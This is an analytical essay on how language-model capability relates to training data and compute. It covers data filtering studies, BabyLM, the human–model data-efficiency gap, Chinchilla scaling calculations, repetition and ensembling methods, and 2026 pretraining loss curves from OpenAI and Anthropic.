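Later models in the series moved towards larger-scale pretraining. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) extended the approach from code to general language with phi-1.5, again with synthetic textbooks. *Small but Significant* (2025) notes that its successor, phi-2, scored 56.7 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, slightly above the 54.8 of the much larger Llama 2 13B. In 2024 Microsoft trained phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion tokens, and then phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, on about 10 trillion. Training phi-4 therefore took about 8 × 10²³ operations, some 2,000 times as many as phi-1 and slightly more than Llama 3 8B. Microsoft still selected and generated its data carefully, but did so to improve large-scale pretraining.

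### Training on as many words as a child hears

The BabyLM challenge limits data much more strictly. Since 2023, researchers entering it have trained language models on under 100 million words, or under 10 million in a smaller track, to match what a child might encounter. The larger limit is roughly 1/100,000 of Llama 3 8B's training data. The 2026 round adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026), and a separate competition now covers Chinese alone (*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, 2026).

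Small models can learn a lot of grammar from this much text. On the challenge's own tests, the 2023 winners beat some models trained on trillions of words. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the main benchmarks as tests of syntax. A model can recognise that "the keys is on the table" is ungrammatical without being able to plan a trip or find an error in a contract. A good score therefore doesn't show how much data other abilities need.

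Only 39% of the first round's text was the sort of language children encounter, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), and the rest included material such as Wikipedia. A model could go through its text many times, so the limit on words didn't limit computation. In the 2024 round, the organisers found that entries using more training compute generally scored higher, even though every entry in a track had the same limit on data.

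BabyLM's main tracks avoid one of phi-1's problems, because the small corpus is meant to be all the text the model learns from. But the entries, which have no large model to write their training text, are much less capable than phi-1's successors.

### Keep the best text or keep everything?

Phi-1 and the BabyLM entries each made several passes over a small body of text. A developer with a huge web crawl can likewise select the best few percent and repeat it, or train on everything, including the spam. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared these options in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used standard filters to make five smaller collections from it. The loosest filter kept 50% of the text, and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2%. They then trained models of several sizes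 on each collection, for up to hundreds of passes, and compared the lowest loss each could reach.

Unfiltered text was the worst choice with little compute, but with enough compute it was the best for every model in this comparison with at least 330 million parameters. A model with 15 million parameters never caught up when trained on unfiltered text, and showed no sign that it would. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, so Mohri's team also tried a version with 100 million, but unfiltered text still gave better results. The team measured all losses on text of fairly good quality, including educational web pages, so the test didn't reward models for learning to predict spam.

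Even deliberately useless text did surprisingly little harm. The researchers added documents made of random strings and others with their words shuffled. Small models did worse, but with enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with most amounts of shuffled text than with none. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, so the model can learn that they are related.

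Mohri and colleagues explain the difference between small and large models with a simple network that has room for *r* unrelated patterns. If the patterns have strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + unavoidable noise

Suppose the training text contains two useful patterns, with strengths 3 and 1, and a junk pattern with strength 2. A network that can learn only two patterns learns the stronger useful one and the junk, so it misses the weaker useful one and has an error of 1² = 1. Filtering out the junk lets it learn both useful patterns. A network that can learn three patterns learns them all anyway, so filtering gains nothing and may remove something useful. Real models are far more complicated, but this example fits reasonably well with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that junk text does much less damage after longer training.

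Other studies from 2026 seem to disagree. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that, for German, several passes through a small, high-quality set beat a single pass through a larger, less filtered one, and that the benefit continued through seven passes. *FLUX* (2026) found that a large volume of unfiltered text worked badly for training a model with 530 million parameters on 10.6 billion tokens. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) trained models with 6 and 20 billion parameters on four passes through 570 billion selected tokens.

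These results are compatible with Mohri's because the researchers had limited compute. If a developer has only enough compute for one pass through the larger collection, much of that pass will be through poor text. Mohri's team trained on each collection for as many passes as were useful. Each repetition helps less than the last, so the larger collection eventually produces the better model because it contains more that the model hasn't yet learned. Techniques for learning more from repeated text could delay that point.

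Unfiltered text is also a long way from beating filtered text on the whole web. With a billion-parameter model, training on unfiltered text beat a standard filter after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes over a sample of 10 billion tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes. From these trends, Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl archive would need about 10³⁰ operations to beat filtering. That is around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The projection extrapolates to 24,000 times as much text as they tested, so the true figure could be very different.

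Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, draw a similar lesson from Mohri's results. Better data greatly improved their own small models, but they suspect that the benefit shrinks as models grow and have more spare capacity. They also point out that developers now train smaller models on far more tokens than would minimise training compute, because smaller models are cheaper to run. A strict filter leaves too little text for this, so developers have to repeat it dozens of times.

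A model with spare capacity can still learn false claims from text that looks reliable. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model often trained on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. When they searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects, documents supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one. But they chose subjects, such as astronomy and medical genetics, whose terms are rare and easy to search for. The ratio could be much worse for a subject like diet or vaccines.

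## Why do models need far more data than people, and can the gap be closed?

The BabyLM competition limits entrants to about as many words as a child hears, and their models learn grammar but not much else. Children who hear that many words can also follow an argument and learn a new board game from one explanation. Language models that can do such things were trained on tens of thousands of times as much text. If a known method closed that gap, a small project could train a capable model on a modest corpus, and the strong claim would become much more plausible.

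### How large is the gap?

In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a person who hears and sees roughly 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel calls "close to a million fold" more.

Patel's estimate for people is about right. Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years come to about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words at 2,000 words an hour. Patel counts each word as one token, but at seven tokens for every five words the total is nearly 300 million tokens. The estimate for models is less certain because the leading companies don't publish their token counts.

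| Training data | Tokens | Multiple of 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion | 50,000 |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | 120,000 |
| A hypothetical larger corpus | 100 trillion | 330,000 |
| What a million-fold gap would take | 300 trillion | 1,000,000 |

A million is therefore the top of the range, and 50,000 to 330,000 is easier to defend. The gap could also be larger, because recordings suggest that young children hear only a few million adult words a year, not the nearly 12 million that Patel's rate implies.

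Some of the gap comes from breadth. Models are trained on case law, chemistry papers and computer code, in dozens of languages, a range that no person reads. A model that had to know only what one adult knows might need much less text.

Patel makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, and Patel estimates that even counting the previous 16 years of life, the teenager has had at least three or four orders of magnitude less experience than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is 3,600 times the roughly 93,000 hours a person is awake in 16 years, which fits Patel's estimate. Waymo's 200 million miles on real roads are only about 70 times as long, which is well below the estimate, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

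*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is the fullest reply to this kind of comparison. It argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and that known methods could close most of the rest by using more computation.

### Evolution and the genome

Unlike a network with random parameters, a learner driver starts with nearly two decades of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do, and with a brain shaped by evolution.

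The post describes a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues that shows how much people rely on prior knowledge. The researchers hid the cues that players normally use in a simple platform game, for example by replacing meaningful objects with plain blocks and making ladders hard to pick out. Most players could finish the original game in under two minutes. When the main object cues were hidden together, it took over 20 minutes, and many players resorted to memorising moves. Players still understood that objects persist and that their own actions had effects, so the experiment probably understates the value of prior knowledge. It doesn't show how much of that knowledge people inherit, since everyone learns about keys and ladders after birth.

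Patel's objection to the evolutionary explanation is that the genome is too small to contain a pretrained brain. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for a leading model. The genome actually holds only about 0.75 gigabytes, because it has about 3 billion base pairs and each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits. Only part of that concerns the brain. Even if all of it did, it would provide one bit for every 25,000 of the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, so evolution can't have set the connections one by one.

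Evolution could still have supplied something compact, such as curiosity or a general wiring plan that makes useful patterns easier to learn. Some evidence suggests that compact structure helps language models too. Before training a transformer on text, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained it on grids of cells that changed according to randomly chosen rules. To predict the next state, the model had to work out the rule from the preceding ones. Training on about 160 million tokens of these grids made later training on text, mathematics or code up to 1.6 times as fast, and it helped more than training on an extra 1.6 billion tokens of web text. That speedup is still tiny compared with the 50,000-fold gap in data between models and people.

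### Counting the senses

Children also see, hear and touch things while they learn to talk. Most of what a child knows about zebras comes from looking at animals, and the word is only a label for that knowledge. A model trained on text has to infer what a zebra is like from sentences about zebras.

By the LessWrong post's estimate of how much a child sees, a 12-year-old has received 15 times as much data as a model trained on 40 trillion tokens. Each eye sends signals along about a million nerve fibres, at roughly 10 bits a second per fibre. Allowing for overlap between the two eyes, that makes 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12. The model's training corpus contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits if each token carries 4 bits of information.

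Patel puts a person's sensory data at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The post's estimate would come to 600 trillion tokens at 4 bits per token. The estimates differ by a factor of thousands, mainly because nobody knows how to count a signal that barely changes from one moment to the next. For example, a child who looks at a wall for an hour takes in a great many bits but learns almost nothing.

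People who are blind from birth are a better test than either estimate. Patel and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes both point out that they miss nearly all of this visual data and are just as intelligent as everyone else, so sight isn't what makes human learning efficient. But blind children still handle objects, move around and learn what their actions do, so physical experience in general could still be part of the explanation.

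Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This is weaker evidence, because Patel gives no figure and fluent signers can converse all day.

### Learning from the input

A fairer comparison would let both learners start with what they already know and count the examples each needs to learn something new. Models do much better by this measure. A strong model can read the documentation for an unfamiliar programming tool once and then use it correctly, or notice a project's coding conventions and follow them for the rest of a session. The LessWrong post compares this with a child who hears "zebra" once and remembers it; in both cases, most of the learning took place earlier.

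Patel replies that models are inefficient even after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, while developers pay hundreds of experts to teach a model one office skill. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those experts also train the model to a professional standard across many unusual cases. But the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash and reversed facts showed a real difference between what a model can learn from its input and what it can store in its weights.

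A person who reads a manual remembers much of it for months, without the mass of synthetic text that EntiGraph requires. A model that reads the manual in its input has to be given it again in the next session. So models already learn efficiently from material that fits in their input, but are inefficient at retaining it. A hospital could put a new drug's manual in the input, but not everything a doctor learns in five years on a ward.

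### Practising in the imagination

People can also rehearse an action in their heads before they try it. According to the LessWrong post, this explains much of the remaining gap. In model-based reinforcement learning, a network learns to predict the result of each action, and the system then practises using those predictions instead of in the real environment.

Dreamer 4, a 2025 system, learned to predict Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised inside its own predictions and learned to find diamonds, a task that takes thousands of steps, without ever playing the real game. Earlier systems used 100 times as much data and did substantially worse. EfficientZero V2 trained on about two hours of play for each of 26 Atari games and beat the human score on 15. It did very poorly at games that require systematic exploration, scoring 100 points on *Private Eye*, compared with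 about 70,000 for a person.

Nobody has built a learned simulator broad enough to train a general language model this way. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses real programs and automatic checks instead.

Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts as practice. If AlphaZero had learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the other 40 million internally, the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learned. A person who replays a chess game mentally has to stop paying attention to other things, so people can't add millions of imagined games to a normal childhood. Byrnes also denies that earlier experience explains the driving gap, arguing that no existing algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post agrees that some ideas are missing, but gives about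 a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

Byrnes has the stronger argument here because his claim is about systems that exist. The post makes a good case that several causes contribute to the gap, but it doesn't show that their effects multiply to a factor of 50,000. Its other main conclusion is better supported. Most of the remedies it describes use more computation for each real example, so human data efficiency is weak evidence for Byrnes's expectation that someone could train a human-level system on one gaming chip.

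### What would unlimited parameters save?

The post also points to the brain's size. With about 150 trillion synapses, it has roughly 15 times as many connections as the rumoured 10 trillion parameters of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, but larger models do reach a given loss with less data. A formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's model Chinchilla, makes it possible to calculate how much less:

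*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the pretraining loss.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *A* and *B* set the size of the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data.
- α and β set how fast those penalties shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The paper's values are 0.34 and 0.28.

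Training compute is about 6*ND*. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must therefore use about 1% less data. This shrinks the parameter penalty by α% and increases the data penalty by β%. At the best split, the two changes cancel out:

α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β

The parameter penalty is then β/α times the data penalty, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data penalty. With unlimited parameters, the parameter penalty disappears. The developer can then reduce the data from *D* to some smaller amount *D*′, until the data penalty alone is as large as both penalties were before:

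*B*/*D*′^β = (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β

*B* cancels, which leaves

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

Unlimited parameters would therefore cut data needs by a factor of about 8.5, close to the factor of 10 that Patel gives. This factor doesn't depend much on the exact exponents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes α and β as roughly equal in practice, and the factor would be about 8 if both were 0.34 and about 12 if both were 0.28. If models now need 50,000 times as much data as people, they would still need thousands of times as much.

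The factor of 8.5 applies only to models with the best split between size and data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Llama 3 8B trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, so its small size accounts for most of its penalty. With the Chinchilla paper's values for *A* and *B* (406.4 and 410.7), unlimited parameters would cut Llama's data needs about 55-fold, but it would still need about 900 times as much text as a person.

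### How far to trust the formula

The formula is a curve fitted to a few hundred training runs, and it has known faults. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) showed that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that the rounded constants gave biased predictions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse the further they went beyond the runs used to fit it. The formula also assumes that the two penalties are independent. *Skaling* (2026) let them interact, which on one set of runs cut the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds, though it barely improved the predictions furthest beyond the fitted runs.

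A bigger problem for the argument about people is that the formula describes one way of training, in which the model reads each token once under standard settings. The writer Gwern objects to Patel's calculation on these grounds in the LessWrong discussion *Scaling hypothesis 2: are humans just more over-parameterized?* The Chinchilla team were looking for the best use of a fixed amount of computation, not text, so their curve gives only a loose lower bound on how efficiently a network could learn. Gwern is right, and experiments since 2023 have beaten the curve.

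### Reading the same text many times

The simplest change is to reread the text. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff, who later worked on s1, and colleagues found that up to four passes were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, but that later passes added less and less. Their formula gave repeated text a declining value but never a harmful one. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models and found that too much repetition made the loss rise through overfitting, especially in large models. In its simplest form, their correction adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

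penalty = *P* × extra passes × parameters ÷ unique tokens

*P* depends on the training settings. The most useful setting is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so that the model keeps only the patterns that the text continues to support. Raising weight decay to ten times the usual value cut *P* by about 70%.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much models could learn from 200 million tokens, close to the total a person encounters, if computation were free. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling, which works because the models make somewhat different mistakes.

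| Training method | Estimated best loss | Data the standard method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters, unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows extrapolate to models that nobody could build. The best ensemble actually trained, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as training on 3.75 times as much data. With strong weight decay, the penalty for small model size also shrank much faster as models grew, with an exponent of 1.02 instead of Chinchilla's 0.34. Changing a training setting can therefore triple an exponent that the factor of 8.5 depends on.

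The same approach helps with targeted training. Kim's team further trained eight copies of Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together, the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single copy trained on 73 billion tokens with standard settings. Smaller training batches contributed to this efficiency, and alone raised a single copy's score from 30.6% to 34.5%. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also found that smaller batches help with repeated data, even when training has to finish by a deadline.

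Training every member of an ensemble from scratch is expensive. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reduced the cost by collecting many models from a few long runs. The research group Q Labs, where most of them work, trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model as follows:

1. Training starts with large changes to the weights and gradually makes them smaller, which lets the model settle on a good solution. The program saves a copy.
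2. The changes become large again, which pushes the model towards a different solution. The program saves another copy after every two passes through the text.
3. After the first few copies, each new one learns from the previous copy's predictions as well as from the text.
4. The program finds the best weighting of the copies on a small amount of text kept out of training, then averages their predictions.

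After 960 passes in total through 100 million tokens, the combined model matched the loss of an ordinary model trained on 12.9 times as much text. Using eight separate, well-tuned models and far fewer passes already gave a data saving of about 10 times, so most of the gain came from repetition, regularisation and ensembling in general.

### Molecules, DNA and crystals

In November 2026 Q Labs tried a similar method on molecules, DNA and crystal structures (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*). The researchers wrote the data as strings of characters and trained models to predict the next character. They saved 64 copies of the model from each run. They also looped the model, passing each input through the same middle layers two or three times, which adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the data.

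Their models matched standard ones trained on up to 56 times as much unique data for molecules, and up to 24 times as much for DNA and for crystals. In practical tests after fine-tuning, their molecular model beat NovoMolGen, which had trained on about 350 times as much data, on all eight tasks in a benchmark for predicting molecular properties.

These multiples are much larger than the differences in loss behind them. In one molecular run on 20 million tokens, the loss was 0.6095 for a well-tuned model trained on repeated passes over the data, about 0.600 for single copies and 0.5935 for the average of all 64. A standard model whose loss has nearly stopped falling needs a great deal of extra data to improve by another 2%. The comparison with NovoMolGen is also between different designs, so more efficient use of data may not explain the whole difference.

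The results on molecules also don't transfer directly to a general language model. The rules of chemistry apply to every molecule in the collection, so rereading a small sample can teach a model a lot about the rest. Rereading English text can improve a model's grammar and reasoning in the same way, but it can't supply facts that the text leaves out.

### Paying for data with computation

Four passes through a text take no more computation than one pass through four times as much new text, so the first savings in data require almost no extra computation. Beyond that, the extra computation grows quickly. The *q0* run of 960 passes processed 96 billion tokens, about 75 times the 1.29 billion in one pass through the equivalent new text. Each token also went through a third of the model's layers five times, which more than doubled the computation per token. For a model of the same size, Mandal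 and colleagues therefore used roughly 170 times as much training computation to save about 92% of the data.

Each prediction from 64 looped copies of the molecular model also takes about 170 times as much computation as one from a single copy without loops. Developers can avoid much of this extra computation by distilling the copies into one model. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by eight others of the same size, and it kept 83% of the benefit of combining them.

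A laboratory with only two million known crystal structures may find this well worthwhile, but a company that already spends most of its budget on one pass through 15 trillion tokens can't afford 170 times as much computation. Repetition also has diminishing returns. In particle physics, *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) found a limit to what repetition could add, and each further improvement took more computation than collecting new data would have.

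The *q0* experiment is also a fairly direct test of how close these methods come to human learning, because its 100 million tokens are about 70 million words, fewer than a child would encounter by age seven at Patel's rate. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the best version scored 49%, compared with about 25% for guessing and 30% for the ordinary models that Q Labs trained on the same amount of text. On PIQA, which asks for the more sensible of two ways to do an everyday task, it scored 68%, compared with 50% for guessing and 56% for the ordinary models. This is a large improvement, but a seven-year-old has far better common sense about everyday tasks.

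More drastic changes might do better. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) proposes training an extremely large network on a small, varied and carefully filtered collection, with very large changes to the weights at each step. The model would perform poorly for most of the run and memorise little, then settle on solutions that generalise much better. Gwern considers the idea "unlikely" to be right. Testing it properly would take a model with several trillion parameters, which only a few organisations could train.

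## How much recent progress came from pretraining and how much from later training?

The few organisations that could train a network as large as the one Gwern describes have mostly instead kept pretraining on huge text collections and added more and more training afterwards. Outsiders could only guess how much each stage contributed until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published about four years of pretraining losses for its models. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December.

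### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki released figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same internal code, which it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was hardly better at prediction, as Mowshowitz points out. The main exception to this slow progress was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025. From GPT-5.3 onwards the loss fell steeply, and it is now below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics.

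If these losses are averages per token using the natural logarithm, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, compared with 40% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.76.

Cotra and Denain of the evaluator METR fitted two connected straight lines to the record of the loss. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate. The exact ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gives a range of roughly four to ten.

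### Equal loss, unequal ability

Judged by loss alone, OpenAI made almost no progress between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Anyone who used its models in those years knows that they improved a great deal. Kaplan made the point by setting OpenAI's losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
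|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3 less than a year apart. The loss barely changed between them, but the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting code but scored 12 points lower on the index. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither of those two models used long reasoning before answering, so better pretraining was still helping.

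Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of its curve and OpenAI's are comparable, not the losses themselves.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. That is probably right, but Epoch AI points out that developers used more reinforcement learning, their models began to write out long reasoning, and the models used more computation for each answer, all within the same few months. The extra computation for each answer is neither pretraining nor later training. A company could also give GPT-4o more computation by taking many answers and choosing the most common one, but without suitable training it would probably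 gain much less than o3 does.

All of these models had already undergone large-scale pretraining, so the 22 points support only the weak claim. OpenAI has not published a comparison like this for a much weaker base model.

Pretraining loss once looked like a better guide to ability than it does now. In experiments by Du (2024), transformers with the same pretraining loss did equally well on a range of tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training text. On some tasks, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level. But those models shared a design, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same training text. Since 2022, OpenAI has changed its models in many ways and added a great deal of later training, whose effects pretraining loss doesn't measure.

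The loss levels at which new abilities appear are also much easier to identify afterwards than to predict. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would come at which loss. The model that began producing results in mathematics at a loss of 0.76 presumably had extensive later training too, so we can't tell from its success what the lower loss achieved by itself.

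### Why did the loss start to fall faster?

OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against training compute, which would help show whether OpenAI used more compute in 2026 or used it better.

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of the amounts involved. When a developer splits compute in the best way between parameters and tokens, the part of the loss above the floor *E* is proportional to

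compute^(−αβ/(α+β)) = compute^(−0.154)

so ten times as much compute removes about 30% of that part. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left, which is a smaller amount. If a company multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, its loss should therefore fall more and more slowly, and in 2026 OpenAI's did the opposite.

With unchanged methods, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 6 times as much compute if the floor is 0.3, and about 74 times as much if it is 0.6. The floor is hard to estimate from outside OpenAI. The exponents come from older models trained mostly on web text, so even this wide range is only a rough guide.

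The most ordinary explanation for the break is a backlog of improvements at OpenAI. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and used computing power that it had been unable to use before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months passed between Spud and the base of GPT-6.2, which is long enough for another very large run. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it.

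Two facts support this. Going by Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released over a year earlier, so part of the fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI's main models to a level it had already reached with a bigger one. The break is also smaller over a longer period. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model that solved major mathematics problems in the autumn of 2026, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or 0.043 a year, which is twice METR's slow rate but little more than a quarter of its fast one. If gw is right, the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

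But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain a speed-up at Anthropic. METR updated its analysis after Anthropic published its curve, and Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR attributes some of the difference to the earlier period, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. So OpenAI's troubles probably explain why its trend changed so sharply, while something else, perhaps new hardware or better methods, helped both companies.

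Mowshowitz also relays a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a different tokenizer with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token covers more text and is harder to predict. A loss of 0.904 per new token would then equal about 0.86 per old token. In that case, GPT-4o would have been a real improvement on GPT-4, and the flat stretch would be partly due to the tokenizer change. But that would not explain a steep fall two years later, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

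The philosopher Toby Ord raised two further objections: the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and recent models have trained more heavily on code. Since the test consists of code, more code in training would lower the loss even if the models had become no better at predicting anything else. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The best evidence on the code objection comes from *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, in which Ivanov measured open models' losses on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material. The three sets of results correlated strongly, which makes the objection less worrying, although a company that shifted its training towards code more sharply than the open developers did could still get a misleading curve.

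### Why capability scores show no matching break

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows scores on practical tests rising faster from early 2026, though one might expect that if base models suddenly began to improve seven times as fast.

METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a short research note that had less review than METR's full reports. They suggest that a model's score depends on how good its base is and how well it uses extra output, such as long written reasoning. Both indexes let models write as much as is useful. In their explanation, OpenAI's models improved from 2024 to 2025 mainly by using their output better, while their bases stayed about the same. In 2026 the bases improved quickly, and gains in the use of output may have slowed. Together, the two kinds of progress could produce a fairly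 steady rise in scores.

This explanation fits the scores of GPT-4o and o3, as well as OpenAI's own observation that reasoning in writing does not lower a model's perplexity. That observation suggests that prediction and the use of long reasoning are partly separate abilities. But an explanation with two separate causes can fit nearly any pair of curves, so it needs a separate test. Researchers could give all of OpenAI's models the same small limit on output. If the METR group is right, scores under that limit should rise slowly until early 2026 and then jump.

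It may simply be too early to tell. Only a few models have come out since February 2026, and nobody knows how many points a given fall in loss should add to the index at this level.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later posts) looked at each company's best models separately. The index's pace roughly doubled in 2024 because of models from OpenAI, which was the first to release reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in this way until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

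The blogger suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same jump from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI made a year earlier, though many people attribute it to AI tools that help with Anthropic's research. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI assistance, because coding agents were not good enough in 2024. And if AI assistance had added to the gains from reinforcement learning, one might expect the leading model to have sped up twice, to four times the original pace, but each company sped up only once.

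This is a good argument against treating Anthropic's break as proof of a new cause, but it doesn't rule out AI assistance, since two similar accelerations can have different causes and the data are sparse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 10 points higher at about the same loss, so later training was already helping Anthropic well before late 2025. Even if AI tools did speed up the research, that would not tell us which stage of training improved, because they could speed up work on either reinforcement learning or pretraining.

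### Progress at a fixed loss

Open models allow a more systematic estimate, because anyone can measure the loss of their base models. On 30 November 2026, Ivanov published one for 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each, he needed two things:

- the score of the finished model on the Epoch Capabilities Index
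- the loss of its base model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, on text published after all the models' training data ended

Ivanov then fitted the equation

score = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × release date in years

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. The constant *c* is how much scores rise per year when the loss stays the same, estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). So if two companies start from equally good base models and one releases its finished model a year after the other, the later model should score about 7 points higher. The equation accounts for 90% of the variance in scores.

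For comparison, Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method for tracking the leading models to open ones and found that the best of them improved by 13.3 points a year. The share of that pace that occurs at a fixed loss is

6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Using web text instead of code to measure loss hardly changed the result. Looking at models from only one company changed it more, but every version stayed consistent with 52%.

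Much of the 52% could still depend on pretraining that somebody else did, because "at a fixed loss" only means that the model's own base did not get better at prediction. The figure is therefore not evidence that half of recent progress came from later training and half from pretraining.

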